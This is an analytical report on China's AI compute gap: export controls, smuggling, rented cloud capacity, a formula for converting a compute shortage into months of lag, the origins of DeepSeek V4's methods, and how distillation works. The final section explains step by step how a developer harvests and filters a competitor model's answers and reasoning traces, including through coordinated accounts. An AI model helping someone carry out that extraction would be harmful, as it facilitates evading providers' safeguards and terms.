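Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's A100 freely until October 2022, when the United States restricted exports of advanced chips. Nvidia then designed weaker versions for China and sold each one until the United States tightened the limits again. The last, the H20, accounts for nearly half of the legal total. It has enough memory bandwidth to run finished models well, but it is poor for training new ones because it has only about 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed.

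ChinaTalk left out possible sales of the stronger H200, which regulators had not settled. Such sales could quickly increase China's compute. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping the controls, calculates that three million H200s would give China more compute than its own chip production could provide until at least 2028. Sales on that scale would roughly double ChinaTalk's total.

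Huawei's Ascend chips make up more than three-quarters of the domestic compute. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory stacked beside an AI chip's processor. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's own supply of this memory in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000 H100e, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, or 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee.

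Chinese chips are also harder to train on. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the chips' software as bug-prone and poorly documented, and expects developers to prefer Western chips for training whenever they can get them. This is changing to some extent. Tom's Hardware reports that DeepSeek is moving its software to Huawei's chips, and the delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether Meituan's claim is technically plausible.

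Rented capacity is the largest and least certain channel in ChinaTalk's estimate. Much of it is in South-East Asia, where the largest rented cluster is one that Oracle runs for ByteDance in Johor, Malaysia. Cloud companies do not disclose how much they rent to Chinese customers, and *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* could only narrow the amount to between 670,000 and 9 million H100 equivalents. ChinaTalk doubted that Chinese laboratories could use these distant chips for large training runs, but Moonshot apparently does. It trains on rented compute and gives priority to overseas providers, according to a Reuters report in The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), which relies on unnamed sources.

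Estimates of chip smuggling start from known cases. In the largest, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of equipment to a front company that sent it on to China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) counted allegations covering almost 300,000 H100e. It reduced that total to allow for chips that may never have arrived, then scaled it up on the assumption that about a quarter of all diversion is detected. It made a second estimate by multiplying the number of sellers on China's grey market by their likely sales. Combining the two gives 660,000 H100e smuggled by the end of 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Much of that range comes from uncertainty about the detection rate, which could plausibly be between 10% and 80%. Trade records lend some support to large-scale smuggling, since China recorded $3.8 billion of server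 imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

### The rule of 19 November 2026

Until recently, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not consider renting out computing capacity an export, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. An operator generally needed a licence for its chips only if Chinese companies were buying them or using more than half of the data centre's compute. A rule in force since 19 November 2026 goes much further.

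According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives companies with a Chinese headquarters or parent access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's total processing performance is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An H100 counts as 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800 units, so the threshold is roughly 750 H100s. At a third of their rated speed, these would take about seven months to complete the training run of 9 × 10²⁴ operations described in the first section.

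The rule also covers chips already installed, because BIS treats a switch to serving large Chinese customers as a new transfer. Operators that were already renting to such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence, and BIS decides each application individually. Data centres that share work count as one, so scattered small rentals might stay below the threshold, but they are of little use for a large training run, which needs connected chips. The rule also applies to training a model on a Chinese company's behalf, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). It exempts systems that only recommend products or content. Separately, most shipments of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence unless the recipient is American.

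The rule may not survive in its current form. BIS had earlier urged Congress to pass a bill giving it power over remote access, which Congress has not done. The law firm WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), therefore considers it unclear whether BIS has authority to impose every part of the rule. In any case, the models behind the lag figures in the previous section came out before the rule took effect.

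### Converting a compute shortage into months

Suppose the leading laboratory's compute grows by a factor g every year, and a follower always has 1/r as much. The follower reaches the leader's present level when its own compute has grown r-fold, which takes t years, where gᵗ = r. The lag is therefore

t = ln r / ln g.

With a third of the leader's compute (r = 3) and compute growing fivefold a year (g = 5), the resulting lag is ln 3 / ln 5 = 0.68 years, or about 8 months.

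Better algorithms shorten the wait. If methods improve so that the same compute achieves a times as much each year, and both laboratories get the improvements at once, the follower's effective compute grows by g × a. With a = 3, the lag is ln 3 / ln 15 = 0.41 years, or about 5 months. These are the results in months for other assumptions:

| Leader's compute relative to follower's | g = 5 | g = 5, a = 3 | g = 2.5 | g = 2.5, a = 3 |
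|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 5 | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| 3 times | 8 | 5 | 14 | 7 |
| 6 times | 13 | 8 | 23 | 11 |
| 9 times | 16 | 10 | 29 | 13 |

The ratio r matters a lot but is poorly known. One third is a fair guess for a large Chinese internet company, but is probably too high for a start-up.

Fivefold annual growth is at the upper end of the evidence. The reference page *Compute & Hardware* gives a rate of four to five times a year for the compute used to train frontier models. OpenAI's total compute grew about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025, and the computing power of all AI chips sold has grown only about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. With slower growth, the same compute shortage means a longer lag. The formula also assumes that both sides grow equally fast. If the leader's compute grew fivefold a year and the follower's only fourfold, the lag would lengthen by about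 two months every year.

Uncertainty about the pace of algorithmic progress has little effect on the estimated lag. *Compute & Hardware* cites research by Epoch AI estimating that algorithmic efficiency doubles every 8 months, with a range of 5 to 14 months. This means efficiency grows by a factor of 2.8 a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. For a laboratory with a third of the leader's compute and g = 5, the lag varies only from 4 to 6 months across that range.

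The assumption that both sides learn of improvements at the same time is harder to defend. If the follower learns of each one d years late, the lag becomes (ln r + d ln a) / ln(g × a). A six-month delay raises the lag from 5 months to just over 7. Compute accounts for about 5 of those months, and the late arrival of ideas accounts for the rest.

The same formula gives a rough estimate of the new rule's effect. If China lost all the capacity that ChinaTalk thinks it rents abroad, its compute would shrink by 36%, which would add two to three months to the lag at g = 5. Individual companies could face longer delays. Moonshot reportedly expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it is cut off completely.

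### Comparing the prediction with the measured lag

With a threefold compute shortage and shared algorithms, the formula predicts a lag of 5 to 7 months, within the measured range of 4 to 8. With a sixfold shortage, it predicts 8 to 11 months, at or above the top of that range. The shortage is therefore large enough to account for the entire lag, and Chinese laboratories may be doing better than expected from their chips alone.

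This leaves little room for claims that censorship or a lack of creativity is visibly holding Chinese AI back. It doesn't prove that they do no harm, because the remainder is the net effect of all other factors, which can offset each other. If a shortage of compute set a laboratory back eight months and regulation another three, but learning from American models saved it five, it would be six months behind. An observer who compared only the eight months with the six would wrongly conclude that regulation was harmless.

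Compute alone is also a poor guide to how individual laboratories rank. SpaceXAI had about a third of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025, the same ratio as in the worked example, while Google DeepMind had nearly as much as OpenAI. Yet Interconnects ranked Kimi K3 ahead of both SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind in July 2026. Anthropic, with about two-thirds of OpenAI's compute, had the top-scoring model in late November. Since American companies under the same laws differ this much, a difference of two or three months between a Chinese laboratory's lag and the formula's prediction is not evidence of a national cause.

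Compute alone does not explain how the lag has changed over time either. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) finds that China's share of the world's AI compute has declined, to just over 5% at the end of 2025. If compute alone determined the lag, the lag should have grown, but it fell from 14 months in May 2024 to around seven. Smuggled and rented chips, which Epoch leaves out of that share, may explain part of the drop, as smuggling increased in 2025. The rest must have come from other sources, such as better methods or easier access to American work.

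Institutions partly determine how much compute a country has, so the two are not rival explanations for the lag. American export controls and Beijing's pressure on companies to use domestic chips both affect China's compute, as does money. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, so they could not buy American quantities of chips even if Washington allowed it. This doesn't change the calculation, but holding compute fixed only shows whether Chinese institutions also slow laboratories down in other ways, for example by making researchers less productive with the chips they have.

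### Experiments, final runs and the uses of scarcity

The formula uses a laboratory's total compute, but laboratories can divide the same total very differently. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and serving customers in 2025. Epoch AI found in earlier work that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs, and that other laboratories show the same pattern.

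In a hypothetical example, an American laboratory has 1,200 units of compute and uses 600 to serve customers, 450 for experiments and 150 for the final training run. A Chinese laboratory has 400 units and uses 100 for customers, 150 for experiments and 150 for the final run. The Chinese laboratory matches the American one on the final run but has a third as much compute in total and for experiments, a gap worth 5 to 8 months at g = 5. Which comparison is right depends on how many experiments the Chinese laboratory can skip by using published research and American model outputs.

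Scarcity might also make engineers more economical, as Alvin Graylin suggested about the chip controls. Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, makes a stronger claim, that efficient engineering has broken the link between large-scale training and ability. His main example is DeepSeek-V3 from December 2024. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, so it uses 37 billion of its 671 billion weights at a time. By the usual rule of thumb, training it on about 15 trillion tokens took some 3 × 10²⁴ operations, an eighteenth of what a model of that size would need if it used every weight. (Such a model would probably also have been more capable, so the true saving is smaller.)

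Grogan overstates his case by comparing the reported training cost of DeepSeek-R1, under $6 million, with Amodei's forecast that frontier runs would cost $5–10 billion by 2025 or 2026. The R1 figure excludes earlier experiments, and Amodei was predicting the cost of larger models. Grogan also notes that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less pre-training compute than GPT-4.5. But OpenAI's total compute roughly quadrupled that year, which suggests that it was using its chips for other things, not that it needed fewer.

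A weaker version of the argument is more plausible. If scarcity made a Chinese laboratory twice as efficient as its American rivals, a sixfold shortage would have the effect of a threefold one, and at g = 5 the lag would be three to five months shorter. Such an advantage would be hard to keep. Grogan himself notes that DeepSeek's methods are in public reports and that several originated in American research. He thinks American companies neglect them because their investors profit from high spending on compute. If he is wrong, those companies can apply the same methods to far more chips. A laboratory also needs experiments to discover efficient methods, and scarcity limits how many it can run.

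## Which algorithms came from abroad and which were developed in China

Chinese laboratories describe their methods in long technical reports, so anyone can check Grogan's remark that several of DeepSeek's methods began in American research. This involves listing the methods a report names, finding when each first became public, and recording where its inventors were working at the time.

The citations in a technical report are only a starting point for tracing where a method came from. For rotary position encoding, which represents the order of the tokens, DeepSeek cites a 2024 journal article, but engineers at Zhuiyi Technology in Shenzhen had posted the method online in 2021. For fill-in-the-middle training, in which a model learns to supply a missing passage, DeepSeek cites its own earlier work, although OpenAI published the method in 2022. Location can also mislead. Residual connections,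 which carry information past each layer of a network, were developed in Beijing, but at a laboratory owned by Microsoft, an American company. Because almost every method improves on an older one, a table of origins needs a separate column for the older idea.

The table below covers the main methods in DeepSeek V4, from the technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

| Part of the model or its training | Earlier idea | Version in V4 |
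|---|---|---|
| Basic network | Attention, University of Montreal, 2014 | Transformer, Google, 2017 |
| Experts | Mixture of experts for language, Google, 2017 | DeepSeekMoE, DeepSeek, January 2024 |
| Attention over long texts | Sparse attention, OpenAI, 2019 | Compressed sparse attention, DeepSeek, 2026 |
| Sharing within attention | Multi-head attention, Google, 2017 | Multi-query attention, Google, 2019 |
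| Word order | Fixed position codes, Google, 2017 | Rotary encoding, Zhuiyi, 2021 |
| Links between layers | Residual connections, Microsoft in Beijing, 2015; hyper-connections, ByteDance, 2024 | Constrained hyper-connections, DeepSeek, December 2025 |
| Predicting several tokens ahead | ProphetNet, Microsoft in Beijing, 2020 | Multi-token prediction, Meta, 2024, adapted by DeepSeek |
| Optimiser | Muon, online group led from the United States, 2024 | Muon adapted for large models, Moonshot, February 2025 |
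| Activation function | SwiGLU, Google, 2020 | SwiGLU with capped values, OpenAI, 2025 |
| Reinforcement learning | Proximal policy optimisation, OpenAI, 2017 | Group relative policy optimisation, DeepSeek, February 2024 |
| Merging specialist models | On-policy distillation, Tsinghua University and Microsoft, 2023 | Version with more than ten teacher models, DeepSeek, 2026 |

Chinese organisations developed seven of the eleven versions of methods that V4 uses, but eight of the eleven earlier ideas behind them came from outside China. These counts don't measure how much each method contributes. V4 could not exist without the transformer but would probably lose only a little without hyper-connections. The V4 report also describes the training data only in general terms, and citations would not show what DeepSeek's staff learned in earlier jobs.

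### Multi-head latent attention

DeepSeek introduced multi-head latent attention with DeepSeek-V2 in May 2024 to save memory. In each layer of a model, attention computes three lists of numbers for every token, called the query, key and value. It compares the newest token's query with the keys of all earlier tokens, then mixes their values according to how well the keys match. Many copies of this process, called heads, run in parallel. The server stores old keys and values to avoid recomputing them. This store, the key-value cache, grows with the length of the text and limits how many customers one chip can serve.

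With n heads of d numbers each, the cache takes up 2nd numbers per token in every layer. Wang and Kantarcioglu (2025), in *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques*, explain how DeepSeek shrinks it. The layer multiplies the token's internal state h by a learned matrix, which gives a much shorter list c = Wh, and the server stores only c. Two further matrices can turn c back into keys and values:

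k = W_K c and v = W_V c.

The match between a query and a key is qᵀk = (W_Kᵀq)ᵀc, so the server can apply W_Kᵀ to the query once and compare the result with every stored c, without rebuilding the keys. Rotary encoding would prevent this because it rotates each key according to the token's position. DeepSeek therefore keeps the position in a separate short key that all heads share.

DeepSeek-V2 has 128 heads of 128 numbers, so standard attention would store 32,768 numbers per token in each layer. Latent attention stores 512 for c and 64 for the position, or 576 in total, which is 98% less. Over 60 layers and a text of 131,072 tokens, at two bytes per number, the cache falls from 515 gigabytes, which is more than six H100 chips can hold in memory, to 9 gigabytes.

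DeepSeek advertised a saving of 93.3% compared with one of its older models, which already shared keys and values between heads. That figure includes a further saving from storing each number in fewer bits. DeepSeek also reported that latent attention was more accurate than standard attention. Wang and Kantarcioglu find this surprising, because the short list contains less information than full keys and values. They suspect that the separate position key causes the improvement, but DeepSeek published no experiment that tests this.

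V4 uses a different kind of compression. But Moonshot uses a version of latent attention in some layers of Kimi K3, according to SemiAnalysis.

### Fine-grained mixture of experts

A router chooses which sub-networks, called experts, process each token. Earlier designs typically used one or two large experts per token. In *DeepSeekMoE* (2024), DeepSeek split each expert into several smaller ones and used proportionally more of them, keeping the amount of computation the same. Choosing 2 experts out of 16 allows 120 combinations, while splitting each expert into four and choosing 8 out of 64 allows about 4.4 billion. DeepSeek also included shared experts that process every token, so the others don't all have to learn the same common knowledge.

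Routers tend to send too many tokens to a few experts, which leaves the others poorly trained and some chips idle. The usual remedy added a penalty for imbalance to the training objective, which somewhat reduced the model's quality. DeepSeek developed a method that reduces quality less. It adds a number to each expert's score, lowering it when the expert is overloaded and raising it when the expert is underused. This number affects which experts the router chooses, but not how much weight their outputs get.

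In V4-Pro, the larger of the two V4 models, each layer has 384 of these small experts and uses 6 per token, plus one shared expert. As a result, the model uses only 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion weights, or 3%, for each token. Kimi K3 takes the design further, using 16 of 896 experts per token.

### Sparse attention

Latent attention makes the cache smaller, but the model still compares each new token with every earlier one, so the work grows with the square of the text's length. Sparse attention skips most of these comparisons, and the hard part is choosing which to keep. DeepSeek's *Native Sparse Attention* (2025) described a model that learns this choice during training.

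*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a simpler version. A small component called the lightning indexer gives each earlier token s a score for its relevance to the current token t:

I(t, s) = Σⱼ wⱼ · max(0, qⱼ · kₛ)

Here qⱼ is a small query, kₛ a small key, and wⱼ the weight of the indexer's head j. The main attention then reads only the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores, which is 1.6% of a 131,072-token text. The indexer still scores every token, so its work grows with L², but it has few heads and uses low-precision arithmetic.

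DeepSeek added the indexer to an existing model. It first froze the model and trained the indexer for 1,000 steps to imitate the full attention pattern. It then trained all the weights together on 944 billion tokens. Performance stayed about the same, and the sparse model scored four points higher than its predecessor on one independent test of long texts.

V4 combines selection with compression. Some layers merge every 4 tokens into one entry and read the 1,024 most relevant entries, while the layers between them merge every 128 tokens and read every entry. With a million tokens, the first kind of layer selects from about 250,000 entries and the second reads about 7,800. Both also read the last 128 tokens uncompressed. DeepSeek estimates that at a million tokens V4-Pro needs 27% of V3.2's arithmetic per token and 10% of its cache. Those savings matter most for agents, whose work can fill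 very long texts, and for a company short of chips.

### Moonshot's scaling of Muon

An optimiser is the rule for adjusting the weights after each batch of training text. For years almost every developer used AdamW, which sets the size of the change separately for each weight. *Muon* (Jordan, Jin and colleagues, 2024) proposes treating each matrix of weights as a whole. Any matrix M of proposed changes can be written as M = UΣVᵀ, where U and V contain directions and Σ contains the strength of the change in each direction. Muon replaces M with UVᵀ, setting the strength to 1 in every direction. Directions that the training data rarely affect therefore get as large a step as the dominant ones.

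An exact calculation would be slow, so Muon applies a formula repeatedly that moves every strength x towards 1:

x → 3.4445x − 4.7750x³ + 2.0315x⁵

A strength of 0.1 rises to 0.34 and then 0.99, but a third step lowers it to 0.71 because the coefficients are chosen for speed rather than precision. For V4, DeepSeek uses the same coefficients for eight steps, then finishes with two steps of 2x − 1.5x³ + 0.5x⁵. These would take 0.71 to 0.97 and then to 1.00.

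*AdaMuon* (2025) describes two problems that arose with larger models. The weights could grow too large for the 16-bit number format used in training. Muon also works only on matrices, so developers still had to train the other weights with AdamW and tune its settings separately. Moonshot solved the first problem by shrinking all weights slightly at each step. For the second, it matched the size of Muon's changes to AdamW's. For a matrix with m rows and n columns, the typical entry of Muon's change, UVᵀ, is 1/√max(m, n), so larger matrices get smaller changes. Multiplying by 0.2√max(m, n) gives every matrix a typical change of 0.2, so developers can keep the settings they tuned for AdamW. *MuonAll* (2025) reports that Moonshot tested this by training Moonlight, a model with 16 billion weights, on 5.7 trillion tokens.

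Estimates of Muon's efficiency gain over AdamW vary widely. Moonshot found Muon about twice as efficient, according to *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026). *Muon* (2025), a study of the optimiser in models with latent attention and mixture of experts, found that it needed 48–52% of AdamW's compute. But *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) found a saving of only 10–15% in training tokens. One possible reason is that some teams tuned AdamW less carefully than others, which would make Muon look better by comparison.

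It was also unclear whether Muon would work for the largest models. *Dion* (2025) calculated that with the software then available, Muon could add 278 days to the training of a model with 405 billion weights. But DeepSeek used it for V4-Pro, which has four times as many weights. DeepSeek wrote better software, and the model's small experts also helped, because Muon needs less computation per weight when matrices are smaller. DeepSeek also trained on up to 94 million tokens per step, so it needed only about 350,000 steps, compared with the million that *Dion* assumed.

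### Group relative policy optimisation

In reinforcement learning, the training program has to decide whether an answer was better or worse than expected. OpenAI's proximal policy optimisation trains a second network to predict the reward, usually one about as large as the model itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which does without this network. The model writes several answers to the same question, and their average reward serves as the expectation. The advantage of answer i is

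Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r),

where rᵢ is its reward and std(r) is the standard deviation of the rewards in the group.

Suppose a model writes four answers and only the first is correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. The program then makes every token of the correct answer more likely and every token of the wrong answers less likely, in proportion to these advantages, with a limit on how far one update can go. If all four answers are right or all four are wrong, the model learns nothing from the comparison. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses a later variant, DAPO, that leaves out such questions.

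In the original experiment, DeepSeek sampled 64 answers per question, and training with GRPO raised a small model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%. If only one of the 64 answers is correct, the standard deviation is so small that dividing by it raises that answer's advantage to 7.9, so a lucky guess on a hard question can have a large effect. For V3.2, DeepSeek stopped dividing by the standard deviation. With one correct answer in four, the advantages would then be 0.75 for the correct answer and −0.25 for each of the others.

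### How ideas arrive: from o1 to R1

Most of the foreign methods in the table came from papers. Released code, including code that comes with open weights, provides finer details, such as Muon's coefficients, which DeepSeek copied exactly. DeepSeek credits the cap on activation values to OpenAI's publications from 2025, the year OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models. New employees bring unpublished know-how.

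A laboratory can also learn a lot just from seeing that a competitor has succeeded. If only one of ten equally promising research directions works, and each takes two weeks to test, finding it takes 5.5 attempts on average, or 11 weeks. If the competitor's product lets the laboratory rule out seven of the ten, the average falls to two attempts, or 4 weeks, even though the competitor has published nothing.

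When OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024, it announced that reinforcement learning had taught the model to reason at length before answering. It published charts showing that accuracy rose with the compute used for training and for reasoning, but it did not disclose the algorithm and hid the reasoning traces from users. DeepSeek previewed its own reasoning model ten weeks later. It released R1, with its weights and a detailed paper, on 20 January 2025, 130 days after the o1 preview. Moonshot presented its reasoning model, Kimi k1.5, the same day.

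DeepSeek published its own algorithm, GRPO, seven months before o1, so it did not need OpenAI's. But *DeepSeekMath* limited each answer to 1,024 tokens, which leaves a model little room to try an approach, notice a mistake and start again. For R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of R1, DeepSeek applied GRPO to its V3 base model, checked the answers with simple rules and let the reasoning grow to thousands of tokens. Accuracy on a mathematics contest rose from about 16% to more than 70%.

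The R1 paper also describes two failed approaches: a model that scores each step of the reasoning, and a search through many possible continuations. Outsiders had suspected that o1 used one or both. If DeepSeek had known OpenAI's method, it would probably have skipped any approach OpenAI had not used. Most likely, DeepSeek learned from o1 where to put its effort and worked out the method itself. Two Chinese reasoning models appeared on the same day, which also suggests a common trigger. How long DeepSeek would have taken without o1 is unknown, but it was already using reinforcement learning for mathematics and might well have built a reasoning model later. OpenAI has separately alleged that DeepSeek also trained on answers from OpenAI's models.

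### After American laboratories stopped publishing

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size, design, data and training method. Anthropic and Google have since disclosed little about their best models either. V4's sources reflect this secrecy. In the V4 report, DeepSeek credits no major method to a closed American flagship model of the past three years. The American methods it uses from 2024 onwards come from Meta, an informal online group and OpenAI's publications around an open-weight release. For on-policy distillation, DeepSeek also cites a 2025 article by the American start-up Thinking Machines Lab.

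Secrecy doesn't seem to determine how long Chinese laboratories need to catch up. OpenAI kept the methods behind both GPT-4 and o1 secret, yet a Chinese model took 14 months to pass GPT-4 on Epoch's index, while R1 followed o1 in just over four months. These are only two cases, and matching GPT-4 required a very large pre-training run, whereas DeepSeek could add reasoning to a base model it already had. Keeping a method secret may protect a leader for only a few months when followers have the compute to search for it.

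Chinese laboratories now rely on each other's publications. DeepSeek built on ByteDance's hyper-connections and Moonshot's version of Muon, and Moonshot uses DeepSeek's latent attention. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), Z.ai also trained GLM-4.5 and GLM-5 with Muon. This sharing helps companies short of chips, since one laboratory's large experiment can spare several others from repeating it. It probably also makes them less dependent on American papers than they were in 2023. American laboratories can read these reports too, but DeepSeek has to guess how Claude or GPT works.

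### Efficiency in catching up and at the frontier

People often confuse two kinds of efficiency when discussing Chinese AI. Catch-up efficiency is how much less compute a follower needs to match an ability another laboratory reached earlier. Frontier efficiency is how far a laboratory can advance the best existing ability with a given amount of compute. Catching up is easier because the follower knows the goal is reachable and can use methods that have appeared since.

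Epoch AI estimates that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability falls 2.8-fold a year. Over seven months, this implies a reduction of 2.8^(7/12), or about 1.8-fold, with a range of 1.4 to 2.6. A Chinese laboratory that matches a seven-month-old American model with half the compute is therefore roughly on trend, although press reports usually present such a result as a sign of exceptional engineering.

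In DeepSeek's tests before post-training, V4-Flash scored higher than V3.2 on 17 of 24 benchmarks, with roughly 30% less training compute. V4-Flash, the smaller V4 model, uses 13 billion weights per token and trained on 32 trillion tokens, which by the rule of thumb took 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations. V3.2 uses 37 billion weights per token, and its base model trained on at least 15.7 trillion tokens, which took at least 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations.

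That saving is much smaller than the reputation of Chinese engineering would suggest, though it is a minimum because V4-Flash is also the better model. DeepSeek seems to have put more of its effort into reducing running costs. V4-Flash uses about a third as many weights per token as V3.2. A smaller model needs more training text to reach a given quality, but it is cheaper to run.

*kimi k3 reveals how a giant frontier ai model works* reports Moonshot's claim of a larger gain, that K3's training was about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor's, measured by the model's improvement per unit of compute. Moonshot credits new attention methods, sparser experts and better data, but no outsider has confirmed the figure. If the predecessor is Kimi K2, which was a year older, the rate is close to Epoch's general estimate.

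Outsiders cannot measure the efficiency of the American laboratories' frontier models, because the laboratories publish neither their methods nor the compute behind their best models. The nearest substitute is the rate at which each laboratory's scores rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scaling01 estimated in July 2026 that Z.ai gained 16.2 points a year and Moonshot 13.8, compared with 14.3 for OpenAI and 18.1 for Anthropic (25 if Claude Mythos Preview is included). These rates partly reflect additional chips. China's share of the world's AI compute has been falling, so if Z.ai and Moonshot kept pace with OpenAI while their compute grew more slowly, their efficiency must have improved faster.

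However, most of that extra improvement could come from following the leaders. Scaling01 lists several possible reasons why some Chinese laboratories have recently gained faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index, including that the leaders show which directions work and that popular tests are easy to train for. A laboratory would lose both advantages if it overtook the leaders. Extending the trend until Chinese models pass American ones assumes that Chinese laboratories would keep improving as quickly after taking the lead.

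### Refining and inventing

Critics often say that Chinese laboratories refine known methods but do not open up new ones, and DeepSeek's V4 gives this view considerable support. Mixture of experts, sparse attention, Muon and reinforcement learning for language models all existed before Chinese laboratories improved them. Even GRPO's central idea, judging each answer against others to the same question, has a precedent in 2019 work by researchers in Amsterdam. The changes that redirected the whole field, such as the transformer, very large-scale pre-training and long reasoning, appeared first in American companies. DeepSeek's own V4 report puts the model about 3 to 6 months behind the best ones in reasoning.

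Refining and inventing are harder to separate than critics assume. Google's transformer itself refined the attention mechanism developed in Montreal. Rotary encoding began at a little-known Chinese company and became standard in language models worldwide, including American ones. R1 also did more than copy o1, since its paper gave other researchers the first detailed public account of how to train a strong reasoning model.

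Researchers abroad have also adopted the Chinese refinements. Meta used GRPO to train SWE-RL, a model for repairing software. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) reports that SWE-RL solved 41% of the tasks in a human-checked version of SWE-bench. PyTorch, a widely used training library that began at Meta, offers Moonshot's adjustment of Muon as an option but defaults to Jordan's original. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) tested Muon on two model designs from Nvidia's Nemotron family, the larger with 72 billion weights, and found that it consistently matched or beat AdamW.

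These examples come from open research and don't show that OpenAI or Anthropic use Chinese methods in their best models. Those companies may have found similar or better techniques years ago without publishing them. Comparing published work makes Chinese laboratories look more inventive relative to American ones than they are, because it leaves out most of what the Americans have done since 2023. But Chinese laboratories have had less compute for the large, risky experiments that open new research directions, so their record so far is weak evidence of what their researchers could do with more chips.

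K3 may provide a better test. Its main attention method, Kimi Delta Attention, is a form of linear attention, which keeps a fixed-size summary instead of a cache that grows with every token. The method extends an earlier design called Gated DeltaNet, so it too began as a refinement. But in *Kimi Linear*, Moonshot claims that a model built mostly on this method outperformed one with full attention in a fair comparison, and that no linear-attention design had done so before. If other laboratories reproduce the result, Moonshot will have shown that developers can replace much of the transformer's central component without losing quality.

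## Training on the answers of American models: how it works and what has been shown

Chinese laboratories publish their algorithms but rarely their training data, so outsiders cannot check whether a model was trained on answers from Claude or GPT. Most of the evidence on this practice, known as distillation, therefore comes from American companies that monitor their own servers and from the US government. Most of the rest comes from Chinese research papers, some of which describe the practice openly.

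### From question to trained student

A developer who wants to distil another company's model must choose its questions carefully, because queries cost money and may attract attention. It makes sense to concentrate on skills the developer's own model lacks. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) paraphrases one such prompt, which tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and back up its findings with complete reasoning. A single request like this looks ordinary, but Anthropic became suspicious when variations arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

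The developer then collects the replies, which may be final answers, reasoning traces, or full records of an agent working through a task with software tools. Traces are especially valuable because they give the student hundreds of steps to imitate on a mathematics problem, rather than a one-line answer. American companies usually hide the original traces for this reason. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek asked Claude to reconstruct the reasoning behind finished answers. A reconstruction may differ from the original reasoning but can still teach the student a workable method.

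The teacher can also write tasks or grade answers. Anthropic says that DeepSeek had Claude score answers against a list of criteria for reinforcement learning. In this method the student learns from its own scored attempts, so its training data need not include any text Claude wrote.

The developer then filters the answers, removing duplicates, refusals and mistakes. It finds mistakes by checking mathematical answers against known solutions and running any code. Filtering can make the data better than the teacher's average work. If a teacher solves a problem 40% of the time, four attempts will include at least one correct solution 87% of the time (1 − 0.6⁴), and the developer can keep only a correct one.

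Finally, the developer trains the student on the remaining examples. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation published in The Straits Times, describes a small case. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with GPT-4o mini, and assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages. They then trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further on these examples.

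### Learning from probabilities and learning from text

Let p_T(v) be the probability that the teacher gives to token v, and p_S(v) the student's, each depending on the prompt and the text so far. A company that distils its own model knows both, and its training program minimises

L_prob = Σₜ Σᵥ p_T(v) · ln[p_T(v) / p_S(v)],

where t runs over the positions in the text. This loss is zero only if the student gives every token the same probability as the teacher.

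An outsider has only the token yₜ that the teacher wrote at each position, so the loss becomes

L_text = −Σₜ ln p_S(yₜ),

which is the same as in pre-training, except that the text comes from another model.

Suppose that at some point in a proof the teacher gives "therefore" a probability of 60%, "so" 30% and "hence" 10%, while the student gives them 40%, 40% and 20%. If the student trains on the full probabilities, each step raises its score for "therefore" in proportion to 0.2 and lowers the other two in proportion to 0.1 each. If it trains on text alone, the changes depend on which word the teacher happened to write. If the teacher wrote "therefore", that word's score rises in proportion to 0.6 and the others fall in proportion to 0.4 and 0.2. If the teacher wrote "hence", the score for "hence" rises in proportion to 0.8, even though the student already gives that word too high a probability.

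Averaged over many samples of the teacher's text, the pushes are 0.2, −0.1 and −0.1, the same as with the full probabilities. Training on text therefore has the same average effect, but with more noise. Because the same sentence rarely recurs across long answers, an outsider needs more examples to average out the noise.

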